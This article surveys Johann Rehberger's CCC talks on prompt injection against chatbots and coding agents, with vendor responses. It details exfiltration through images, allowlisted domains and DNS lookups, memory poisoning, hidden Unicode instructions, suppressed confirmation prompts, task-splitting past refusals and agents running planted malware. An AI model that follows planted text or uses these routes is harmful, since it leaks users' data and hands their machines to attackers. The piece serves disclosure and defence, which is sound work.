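# Johann Rehberger's Chaos Communication Congress talks on attacks against LLM applications

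## Who Johann Rehberger is and how he explains prompt injection to hackers

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who looks for ways attackers could turn products built on large language models against their users. He publishes under the name wunderwuzzi on his blog, Embrace The Red. He has given two full-length talks on the subject at the Chaos Communication Congress, the yearly hacker gathering that the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) holds in Germany. The first, in December 2023, covered chatbots, and the second, in December 2025, covered AI agents, products in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions such as editing code or operating a computer.

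Both talks are about prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the intended ones. A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An LLM application puts such a model inside a product, such as a chatbot, document assistant or coding agent. The model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so anyone who can add text to its input has some chance of steering it.

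### From login cookies to language models

Rehberger came to LLM security from conventional security work. The host of his 2023 talk introduced him as a red team director who used to run a red team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to the draft transcript from C3Subtitles (2024), the team that subtitles congress recordings. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Rehberger told the audience that he had also worked in Microsoft's SQL Server database division and had begun teaching himself machine learning about four years earlier, around 2019. He noticed that security and machine learning used different words and had gaps between them, and he hoped the talk would bring the two research communities closer.

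At 35C3 in December 2018, he made his first congress appearance with a lightning talk, a slot of a few minutes open to almost any participant. He spoke about login cookies rather than AI. These small files keep a user signed in to a website, and a thief who copies one can enter the account without the password. The talk drew on his first blog post, published a few weeks before, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *37th Chaos Communication Congress* (2023).

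| Congress | Talk | Date and room | Length | Views by 13 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35C3 | Pass the Cookie and Pivot to the Clouds | December 2018, Saal Borg | under 6 minutes | no separate count |
| 37C3 | NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS | 29 December 2023, Saal 1 | about 43 minutes | 5,034 |
| 39C3 | Agentic ProbLLMs | 28 December 2025, room Zero | about 59 minutes | 65,835 |

The dates, lengths and view counts of the two long talks, CCC's *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS* (2023) and CCC's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), come from their entries on media.ccc.de, the club's video site. The details of the short talk come from the session recording, CCC's *lightning talks day 3* (2018), and the wiki page CCC's *Lightning Talks*. The second long talk drew thirteen times as many views as the first in less than a fifth of the time, probably in part because coding agents had by then become everyday tools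 for programmers. The counts understate the audience because they cover only the club's site, and Rehberger also put the 2023 talk on YouTube.

He does not seem to have spoken in the year between, as CCC's speaker list for 38C3, in December 2024, has no entry for him. It is unclear whether he will speak again this year. On 6 December, CCC's *Die Kursbuchdruckerei vermeldet* (2026) announced two hundred talks by three hundred speakers for 40C3, which runs from 27 to 30 December, but did not name the speakers.

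Academic researchers also cite his work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites at least seven of his blog posts, about products from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others.

### What the model receives

To understand the attacks, listeners first need to know that "The model is stateless", as Rehberger put it on a slide. In *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, Rehberger (2023) describes each prompt as a separate transaction, with the model retaining nothing of what a user asked five seconds before.

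A chatbot nevertheless appears to remember, because the application around the model keeps the history and sends it again every time. When the user writes a second message, the application joins the developer's standing instructions, the first message, the first answer and the new message into one text and sends all of it. On the third turn it sends all of that again, followed by the second answer and the third message. If the application fetched a web page during the second turn, it usually includes that page too. The text the model receives for one response is its context window. The window has a maximum size, and the earliest parts of a long conversation eventually drop out.

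This helps an attacker in two ways, one of which is persistence. A hostile sentence that enters the conversation on turn two is still there on turn ten because the application keeps resending it. Rehberger wrote in the outline he submitted to CCC that the injection lasts as long as the attacker's text stays in the context window.

The other is the mixing of sources. In *Trust No AI*, a paper that collects his findings up to that year, Rehberger (2024) describes prompt injection as, at its core, the mixing of trusted and untrusted data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all end up in a single prompt. Developers can label the parts and train a model to give some labels more weight, but a label only makes some continuations more likely than others. The model can still follow instructions in an untrusted part.

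Rehberger's example for the congress was a harmless attack on a summariser. The developer has written an instruction to summarise the text that follows, and the application inserts the user's text after it. In the example, that text is a request to forget about summarising and print ten evil-looking emoji. When Rehberger tried it, ChatGPT printed the emoji, whereas a human assistant would report that the document contains an odd request for them.

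The application assembled the prompt as its developer had designed it, and the model produced a continuation that fitted the text it got. But the model did not keep the developer's instruction separate from the material it was supposed to apply to. Nobody was harmed, since the same person had written the sentence and pasted it in. If somebody else writes the document and the user asks for a summary of it, that other person can steer the user's assistant. In Rehberger's next example, hidden text in a Google document replaced the summary with a false malware warning and a phone number to call.

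### Who attacks, and what the victim loses

Rehberger bases his threat model on the difference between those two cases. The model describes who may attack, by which route and for what gain. He sorts threats to LLM applications into three classes by attacker.

The first, which he labels misalignment or model issues, covers problems that come from the model itself. It may give biased or offensive answers, state falsehoods, or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Rehberger gave the example of a model that starts doing something strange on the first of April. He thought people should worry more about backdoors, including in models that their makers call open source, because outsiders rarely know exactly what went into the training data.

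In the second class, the user is the attacker. This class includes jailbreaks, in which someone talks a chatbot out of its restrictions, and attempts to print or overwrite the developer's instructions. Rehberger found a commercial example in a course on writing prompts, which included building a bot that took restaurant orders. He found that a customer could tell the bot a drink was free, and it would write out an order with a price of zero. The restaurant could lose money if the system behind the bot didn't check the price.

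The third class is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the model will read on the user's behalf. The user is harmed without having done anything wrong or unusual. This class interested Rehberger most, and he spent the rest of the talk on it.

The categories in this scheme can overlap. A backdoor counts as a model issue, but a third party may well have planted it in the training data. The scheme is most useful for working out whom a developer should distrust. Filtering what users type is a sensible defense against jailbreaks, but it does little against text from a hostile web page.

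In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger credits the discovery of prompt injection to the company Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Riley Goodside drew public attention to it later that year, and Simon Willison named it. For indirect prompt injection, Rehberger referred his congress audience to *Not what you've signed up for* by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), which he believed was the first paper to treat the subject in detail. The paper introduced the concept in February 2023, ten months before the talk. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the person typing the prompt was also the attacker. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could attack other people's applications by placing text where a search or a document lookup would find it, and they tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications.

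*Trust No AI* classifies attacks in the same field by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security people traditionally try to protect.

- Confidentiality means keeping private information private. The cases in the paper range from a user who coaxes out a developer's hidden instructions to an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot collect data from the recipient's inbox. The transfer of such data to an attacker is called data exfiltration.
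- Integrity means protecting information against improper changes. A summary that turns into a scam message fails here. So does an email that changes what the assistant reports depending on who opens it, so that only the chief executive, say, gets the false version.
- Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. Rehberger describes an email that made Copilot refuse to summarise it, and a planted entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it refuse all further answers.

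The paper has eight scenarios under confidentiality, five under integrity and three under availability. Those numbers reflect what one researcher looked for, so they don't measure how common each harm is. Rehberger remarks that people discuss availability less often. The categories also overlap. The Copilot email attack stole data from the inbox by hiding it in invisible characters inside a link, a trick he also discusses under integrity.

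### The panda and the word "exploit"

Rehberger opened the 2023 talk by showing the audience a picture and asking for a show of hands on whether it was a panda or a monkey. They chose the panda, and he congratulated them on the next slide for being human. ChatGPT, which had recently gained image input, had answered that it was a monkey.

The picture refers to a well-known machine learning result from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image-recognition network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled a slightly altered copy a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reprints the example. The researchers used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with small changes, chosen to do the most damage, that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Rehberger told the congress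 that, with his background, he would just call them exploits, the ordinary hacker's word for inputs that make a system misbehave to the attacker's advantage.

The renaming helps an audience that knows exploits but not machine learning. It also hides a difference, which Rehberger acknowledged in passing at the start and explained at the end. Goodfellow and colleagues computed their changes from the network's workings, and traced the weakness to the way such networks respond almost linearly to many tiny changes at once. Rehberger's image contained text saying that the animal was a monkey, which ChatGPT read. His version needs no mathematics or knowledge of the model, and is much closer to the summariser example than to the gibbon one. A network hardened against tiny pixel changes could still be misled by the caption.

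After the panda, Rehberger gave one more example of brittleness before turning to attacks. GPT-4 could not reverse the word "teleporter". Language models work on tokens, chunks that often hold several characters. Rehberger explained that the reversed string had hardly ever occurred in training, so the model gave it a very low probability. With dashes between the letters, each letter became its own token and the model reversed the word correctly. He used the example to show that small changes in wording can determine the output, which attackers also rely on.

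### How far the comparison with remote code execution holds

To explain indirect injection, Rehberger showed a diagram in which a user's application fetches a web page, adds the page's text to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model. He said people in cybersecurity call this remote code execution, which means that an attacker somewhere else gets a machine to run instructions of the attacker's choosing. It is about the most serious flaw a security tester can report. Greshake and colleagues had already made the same comparison, arguing that when an application retrieves outside text, processing untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

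Like many classic software attacks, prompt injection makes an application treat data as instructions. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system and no contact with the victim, only a place to leave text that the application will fetch. The victim then triggers the attack with a routine request. Greshake and colleagues also found counterparts to much of an intruder's usual toolkit, such as a small first injection that fetches a larger one, an injection that persists in stored memory, and one that spreads from mailbox to mailbox like a worm.

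Prompt injection is less predictable than giving a processor an instruction, because a model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. The same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Rehberger mentioned that one of his own demonstrations had not worked very well until he improved the wording.

The larger difference is in what the attacker gains. Code normally inherits the rights of the program that runs it, which can include access to files, the network and other programs. A model has no such rights unless the application gives it tools, which are functions it can call to read email, fetch a page or run a command. Without tools, an injection into a summariser can only change the summary. Greshake and colleagues distinguish the two situations. A compromised model with tools can take unwanted actions or send data back to the attacker, and it can also influence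 the user directly. A model without tools can only influence the user, and this works only if the user believes the answer. That can still cost someone a lot of money, but it is closer to fraud than to a break-in.

Even an application with no tools can leak data, because displaying the model's answer can itself cause network traffic. Several chatbots in the 2023 talk leaked conversations this way, through images. A developer who wants to know how bad an injection could be therefore has to look at everything the application does with the model's output, as well as at the list of tools.

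In products that run code, prompt injection can lead to actual remote code execution. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter let the model write and run programs, and Rehberger's slide about it showed arrows from prompt injection to remote code execution to data exfiltration. This is a more careful claim than the one he made over the diagram, because it treats code execution as a further step that the attacker reaches only if the product offers it. Even then, the programs ran on a separate machine without internet access, so the attacker could get at files the user had uploaded there but not at the user's own computer. Two years later he was testing agents with far wider access. His abstract for CCC lists remote code execution as one result of what he calls the AI Kill Chain, a sequence that starts with prompt injection and ends with a tool running automatically.

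## The 2023 talk: how chatbots leaked their users' data

Rehberger ordered the demonstrations in his 2023 talk so that the attacker gained more and more power. At first, planted text only changed what a chatbot wrote. In later demonstrations, it changed settings in the user's other accounts and sent private conversations to a server the attacker controlled. ChatGPT no longer has plugins, and Google's Bard has become Gemini. Vendors have since fixed most of the flaws he showed, but the leak through images has lasted much longer.

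### Changing the answer

The fake malware warning in Google Docs was the mildest case. Rehberger used the phone number of Google's headquarters in it, so a worried reader who called would not have reached a scammer. He reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Google closed it as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features*. Rehberger thought the impact was probably limited at that point, but readers have little reason to suspect that a document's author also wrote its summary.

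The restaurant bot that accepted a false price went further, because it output the final order in a structured format meant for another program. In the transcript by C3Subtitles, Rehberger compares this with web development in the 1990s, when security checks ran on the customer's side.

He then showed Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. When a user opened a page on his blog and started chatting, Bing Chat took on the role of a hacker. It wrote that it had taken over the chat, and it demanded Bitcoin and threatened to delete the user's files. The attacker had replaced the chatbot's identity and objective, but still controlled only what the user read.

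Rehberger sorted the ways of getting a model to follow planted text into four groups. One group is meant to cancel the earlier instructions, and another leaves them in place and adds a task. A third, large group confuses the model, for instance by encoding the request or switching languages. The last uses automated search to find text that works. Because the methods vary so much, a filter that looks for known phrases will miss many attacks.

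### Acting through plugins

In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, an early kind of tool. Some plugins acted in the user's name through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another. Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI had approved 445 plugins when he checked, 51 of which used OAuth.

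One of these plugins, Chat with Code, connected ChatGPT to the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, and text on the page made it call the plugin, list the user's code repositories and make every private one public, with no further action by the user. In some of Rehberger's tests, ChatGPT had asked the user to confirm the change, so he added to the planted text to prevent this. A safeguard that depends on the model to ask for confirmation is weak, because an attacker who steers the model can suppress the question.

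OpenAI removed the plugin because it did not require user confirmation, but only after an incident that apparently involved no attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes a Reddit post about a ChatGPT conversation that created an entry in a GitHub project, seemingly by accident. The post reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and OpenAI withdrew the plugin within hours.

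Rehberger had built a version that stole email in May 2023. It used a plugin from Zapier, a company whose service links mail, online storage and other apps. A browsing plugin opened the hostile page, the Zapier plugin read the user's latest email, and the browsing plugin then sent a summary to the attacker's site. In the video he played at the congress, the email was about a password reset.

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger calls this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack on websites. In that attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command elsewhere, for example to change the firewall settings on the visitor's router. The browser is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. ChatGPT was also a confused deputy when it used the owner's access to GitHub or email on behalf of a web page.

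The chatbot version also puts a wider range of actions at risk. A browser normally stops the hostile page from reading the other site's reply, so the older attack is mostly useful for making changes. ChatGPT put the plugin's reply into the context window, and Rehberger knew several ways to get data out from there, so even a plugin that could only read email was dangerous.

Zapier responded within 24 hours by adding a confirmation step that required authentication. Authentication was needed because planted text could have made ChatGPT follow a plain confirmation link itself. OpenAI added a store policy requiring user confirmation, but Rehberger noted on his slide that many plugins in the store were still vulnerable.

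### How an image carries data out

Users had to install plugins, but almost every chatbot displayed formatted text. The model writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the chat client (the web page or app the user sees) displays them as formatted text. To include a picture, the model writes only the address of an image file, and the client fetches the file without asking the user.

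A web address can carry extra text, and the server that receives the request can record it. An attacker can therefore plant text that instructs the model to include an image from the attacker's server, with part of the conversation added to the image's address. The model writes the address, and the client sends the data to the attacker when it requests the image, even if the server returns no picture. The attacker can steal anything in the context window this way.

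Rehberger demonstrated this on Bing Chat in April 2023. His planted text made the chatbot wait for two turns of ordinary conversation before producing the image, showing how much control the attacker had over timing. The image's address contained a summary of the page and conversation, plus a password that appeared elsewhere on the same page. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he points out that an attacker who doesn't own the page could still steal whatever else was on it through a reader's comment or an advertisement.

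Roman Samoilenko also published a version of the idea for ChatGPT in April 2023, using a single-pixel image (Willison, 2023). Rehberger credits Samoilenko. Data could also leak through links that the user clicked, or through link previews, which some messaging apps fetch automatically.

An audience member asked Rehberger why he used images when the chatbot could simply visit the attacker's address. He answered that OpenAI had begun asking users for permission before some such visits, and that images avoided this check. The user's own client, not the model's browsing tool, requests the image when it displays the answer, so turning off browsing does not block this method.

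Rehberger's clearest example was a custom version of ChatGPT he built to play tic-tac-toe. OpenAI had begun letting users build such versions, called GPTs, in November 2023, with custom instructions and a choice of capabilities. Rehberger gave his no browsing, code execution, image generation or connections to outside services, so to a user it appeared unable to send data anywhere. Before the game it asked for an email address and a password, supposedly to identify the player, and on every turn it sent what the user had typed to his server through an image that vanished from view. At one point ChatGPT wrote that it was not allowed to ask for passwords, but it still sent the data.

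Rehberger had written this GPT's standing instructions himself, so the attack was not prompt injection in the strict sense. The user was trusting a hostile developer rather than reading a hostile document. OpenAI's check on published GPTs rejected his first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". A few small edits got it through, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. He then limited access to people with the link, to keep the GPT out of OpenAI's planned store. He reported the issue on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the ticket two days later as "Not Applicable".

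Another listener asked whether an attentive user could notice the leak. Rehberger said it depended on the client. Some briefly showed the address as the model wrote it, while others displayed the whole answer at once, so the user would see no sign of the leak.

### Why Google's defence of Bard failed

Google had anticipated the image problem when it gave its chatbot Bard access to users' documents and email in September 2023. Google used a Content Security Policy, a website's rule for where the browser may load content from. Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, got Bard to follow instructions in a shared document and write the address of an image on his server, but the browser blocked the image.

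The policy did allow images from any address under google.com and googleusercontent.com. Anyone can write small programs that run under those domains using Apps Script, Google's service for automating its office software. Rehberger wrote one that recorded whatever text arrived with the request, and the browser let the request through because the address belonged to Google.

Google let people share a document without the recipient's consent, so the victim only had to bring it into a conversation with Bard. In the demonstration, text the victim had typed earlier then appeared in a document belonging to the attacker. Rehberger needed ten tries to find wording that worked, and he had to include examples to teach the model the format, which had not been necessary with other chatbots.

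According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger reported the vulnerability on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix on 19 October. Google had not changed the Content Security Policy, and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google had started filtering data out of the image addresses.

Other companies have since made the same mistake. Willison (2026) described in January how the email assistant Superhuman AI leaked dozens of sensitive messages because its policy trusted docs.google.com, where Google Forms stores data sent to it in a URL. Rehberger found a different weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the policy depended on which site hosted the assistant. He got data out through a font request instead of an image request, and Microsoft finished fixing this in March 2026, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

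Google has gone further with Gemini, which it says does not display images from external addresses (Google, 2025). Even so, Google had to fix a flaw that let data leak through images in Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

### The vendors' record in November 2023

Near the end of the talk, Rehberger listed the status of seven products as of November 2023. He marked Bing Chat, Anthropic's Claude, Azure AI, Google's Vertex AI, Discord and Google Bard as fixed, and ChatGPT as "won't fix". He said OpenAI was the only company that had not considered the problem worth fixing.

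"Fixed" covered quite different repairs, as the four cases with the fullest accounts show.

| Product | Reported in 2023 | Vendor's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April | Fix confirmed 15 June | The browser loads images only from four Microsoft domains |
| ChatGPT | 9 April | "Won't fix" | Nothing by November |
| Claude | 12 July | Closed 26 July | The user must click to show an image |
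| Google Bard | 19 September | Fix confirmed 19 October | Probably a filter on image addresses |

The Claude repair, described in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, stops the automatic leak but still relies on the user not to click, and Rehberger considered it imperfect. The list also covers only the image problem. It includes Google for fixing Bard, although Google had declined to change the misleading summaries in Google Docs. None of these repairs stopped the models from following planted instructions.

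The "won't fix" entry was already slightly out of date when Rehberger showed it on 29 December. He said that OpenAI had begun making improvements about ten days earlier, and that the exploit no longer worked everywhere all the time.

### What became of the leak in ChatGPT

The improvement was a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web page now used an OpenAI service to check whether the image's address was safe. Willison (2023) welcomed the change on 21 December but found it a bit weird that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside domains. OpenAI did not publish the rules for what counted as safe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger wrote that about a quarter of the images he tried in a quick test still loaded, enough to leak a little text slowly.

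The check also ran in the client, so each app needed its own version. The iPhone app lacked it, and in 2024 OpenAI released macOS and Android apps without it. By then ChatGPT had a long-term memory that carried notes between conversations. Rehberger used a hostile web page to store instructions in this memory, and from then on the macOS app sent him everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations.

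OpenAI closed Rehberger's report about false memories in May 2024, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He sent a full demonstration of the data theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the image leak in the macOS app in September. He stressed in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that a web page could still plant memories after the fix.

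In October 2024 he reported several ways past url_safe. One used a Microsoft cloud-storage domain that OpenAI's check allowed, although any customer can open storage there and read the log of incoming requests. The Bard attack had exploited the same weakness with a different company's domain. The flaw was still open in 2025, when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red. By then ChatGPT also included material from a user's past conversations in the context window, so one malicious PDF could expose that too. The security company Tenable (2025) also found a way past the check and reported that it was unresolved at the time.

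Further repairs followed around August 2025. The backup slides for Rehberger's 2025 CCC talk list the cloud-storage bypass as fixed.

OpenAI has since published its rule for loading links in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT automatically loads an address, including that of an embedded image, only if OpenAI's own web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to user conversations, so its index will not contain an address that the model has just made up to carry someone's data. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT must look for another source or show the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites partly because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's.

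This is a much better test than the ones Bard and the early url_safe used, because it checks the complete address rather than the reputation of its owner. Some data can still leak, because the choice and order of public addresses to load can carry a little information. Rehberger had described this limit in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper, as he notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The security company Radware slowly got data out of ChatGPT in a similar way after OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Rehberger suggests that blocking repeated visits to the same address within a session would make this harder.

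He also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the protection or use it. The security company PromptArmor found that the page where developers read logs from their own OpenAI-based applications displayed images insecurely, so a developer who opened a log could set off the leak. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said it was working on a fix. Check Point Research found that data could also leave through a hidden route in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A malicious custom GPT could use this route to pass on what users typed, much as the tic-tac-toe game had done using images.

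## The 2025 talk: how coding and computer-use agents were hijacked

The chatbots in the 2023 talk could leak a conversation, and a few could change an online account through a plugin. The products Rehberger attacked two years later run commands, edit files and operate a desktop, often on the user's own computer. An injection can therefore give an attacker control of the machine and access to the source code and passwords on it.

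An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the current state, such as a screenshot or an error message, and produces the next action. The application carries out that action and adds the result to the context window for the next round. The user may type one request and leave. Each round can bring in text from strangers, such as a web page, a bug report or source code, so an attacker has more places to plant instructions than with a chatbot.

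The damage from a hijack also depends on where the agent runs. Rehberger's CCC slides divide coding agents into cloud products, such as Devin AI and Google Jules, and local ones, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer. An attacker who hijacks a cloud agent gets access to the code and keys the user has given that agent, while one who hijacks a local agent can get access to everything the developer can reach from that computer.

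### The AI Kill Chain and the lethal trifecta

Security people call the stages of an attack a "kill chain" because interrupting any one of them stops the rest. Rehberger's AI Kill Chain has three stages.

1. In the prompt injection stage, the attacker's text enters the context window and the model follows it.
2. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, as ChatGPT did with its plugins. To the operating system, what it does for the attacker looks like an ordinary request from a program the user started.
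3. Automatic tool invocation completes the attack. The application carries out the action without a person approving it.

The first two stages depend on the model's behaviour, which developers can improve but can't guarantee. The third depends on ordinary program code, where developers can add a check that planted text can't bypass. Most of the repairs vendors made after Rehberger's reports were such checks.

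Simon Willison had proposed a different test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), two months before Rehberger published most of his agent findings. Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the user's data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents the theft.

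The trifecta describes what a system can do, so a developer can check for it before an attack. But it covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or install malware needs untrusted content and a powerful tool, but no private data on the machine. The kill chain covers both kinds of attack.

The kill chain also omits attacks in which data leaves through a link that the user clicks, with no tool running automatically. Willison counts such links as external communication. The two descriptions overlap a good deal in practice, because an attacker who can run code can usually also read files and contact other computers. Rehberger used Willison's phrase in the title of a post about OpenHands, another coding agent.

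Willison was especially worried about users who assemble their own agents with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools. Vendors had usually responded to data theft by blocking the route the data took out of the system. A user who adds another vendor's tool can open a new route, and neither vendor can fix the combination.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published his agent findings almost daily. His stated aims were to raise awareness and to draw attention to vendors that had not responded (Embrace The Red, *The Month of AI Bugs*, 2025). He counted over two dozen vulnerabilities. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, including four on the code editor Windsurf and three each on Devin, Jules, Amazon Q and the coding agent Amp.

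Rehberger presented versions of the material at five other events before the congress, and in February 2026 he published a paper version of the CCC talk on the research archive Zenodo. In it, he describes his testing approach and presents the AI Kill Chain as the pattern common to the flaws. He attributes the flaws to three design failures: developers relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated the agents poorly, and in some cases left out human approval.

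The slides on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how Rehberger tested. He had the agent write an overview of its own instructions and tools, and considered which tools could do the most harm and which ran without the developer's consent. One harmless command ran without asking for approval, so he searched the program's code for it and found the full list of commands that needed no approval. He then asked Claude whether anything on the list could leak data.

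This is a sensible way to find flaws quickly. Like his earlier list of harms, the results don't measure frequency, but the same few mistakes recurred at companies that built their agents separately.

### Web content treated as instructions

Anthropic's Claude Computer Use operates a desktop by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Rehberger had it open a web page containing a short request addressed to the computer. The agent downloaded a program from the page, independently changed a file permission that kept it from running, and started it. The program was malware that connected the machine to a command-and-control server, which an attacker can use to direct many hijacked computers. Rehberger calls machines hijacked this way "ZombAIs".

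A human office worker might also run a file from a website, and criminals already exploit this. In a ClickFix scam, they use a fake dialog on a compromised website to persuade visitors to copy a command and run it. The slides list five hacking groups that have used this method, several of them linked to governments. In Rehberger's version, which he calls AI ClickFix, the dialog addressed a computer instead of a person, and Claude Computer Use copied the command and ran it.

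Anthropic closed Rehberger's computer-use report as informative, saying that its disclaimer already described the risk. The disclaimer was accurate, but it left developers to contain the agent themselves.

OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Operator, had more safeguards, including confirmation screens and training to refuse some requests. In an earlier version of the talk, which he recounts in Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger got it to copy a private email address from one site into a page he controlled. The page transmitted text as the agent typed it, so the address leaked before there was a form submission to confirm. OpenAI fixed the problem within weeks, though Rehberger couldn't tell how.

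In his slides, Rehberger counted at least five ways an attacker could use Devin's tools to leak secrets. One tool could make a service on Devin's machine reachable from the internet, and Rehberger used it to expose the machine's files. Devin often refused when given the whole task at once, but consistently complied when given it in parts. A model's refusal of one version of an attack is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

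Later work suggests that agents also cannot rely on labels showing who wrote a text. Coding agents that read bug reports on GitHub consider whether a comment comes from a project maintainer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) showed that an outsider could forge this information inside an ordinary comment. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

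### Commands approved as harmless

Claude Code asked for permission before running a command that could obviously send data out. To spare developers constant questions, Anthropic had also made a list of commands that could run without approval. Some of these look up the internet address for a domain name. Each lookup sends the name across the internet to a server responsible for it, so an attacker who owns the domain can put stolen data in the name and collect it there. The 2023 image leaks similarly put the data in a web address.

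Planted text could make Claude Code read a file and send out its contents without a confirmation prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Rehberger noticed that Claude sometimes refused when the destination was a domain known from security testing, while an ordinary domain always worked. A tester who used only the well-known domains would have overestimated Claude's resistance to the attack.

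Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), had the same leak and a worse problem. One of its approved commands searches for files but can also start other programs, so approving it allowed an attacker to run any program.

AWS describes narrower conditions for the attacks than Rehberger does. According to its *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the code-execution flaw required an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file, and the leak required the developer to accept a suggestion that came from planted text. These conditions rule out an attack on an idle machine, but they are weak protection in normal use because developers often open unfamiliar files with the assistant running. AWS also acknowledges that the commands ran without human confirmation, and its fix was to require confirmation.

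### Text that people cannot see

Human review fails if the reviewer can't see all the text the model reads. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that match the ordinary English letters but don't appear on screen. A model can still read them. Rehberger had used them in 2024 to hide data inside a link, and here he used them to hide instructions.

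Rehberger targeted Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, through a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that contained a visible instruction to add a small comment to the code and a hidden one to add an extra function. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Jules wrote a plan, approved it automatically, added the function and ran the code. An attentive user could have spotted the extra function in the plan, but not in the issue. Rehberger noted that models do not always pick up the hidden text.

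Google released another coding product, Antigravity, in November 2025. It is based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, and it came with flaws that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without the user's approval. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger reports that hidden text in a file made Antigravity download and run malware. Willison (2025) noted at the time that Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection as known issues it was working to fix.

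Rehberger had reported the underlying behaviour to Google on 22 February 2024, when its models were worse at reading such text, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. By the time of the talk, 22 months later, Google had not addressed it in the models or in the API through which applications reach them, so every product built on Gemini had to filter the characters itself. Rehberger called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at interpreting them and said that OpenAI filters them at the API, according to heise online's *39C3*.

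Google's acceptance of that bug is hard to reconcile with its response to other researchers, who reported hidden text in emails and other Google Workspace material. Google declined to fix the problem, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (October 2025). TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google classed it as social engineering, which means deceiving a person. That makes some sense for a misleading email summary, but not for Jules, where the hidden text made the agent write and run code without needing to deceive the user.

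In February 2026 Rehberger still named Gemini, Claude and Grok as models that interpret the characters. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that Claude Code had just begun to detect and refuse them, while Anthropic's website claude.ai had not. Google does not seem to have announced a general fix since then, but it has fixed flaws in individual products. According to CyberScoop, the company Pillar Security reported a separate flaw in Antigravity on 6 January, and Google patched it on 28 February.

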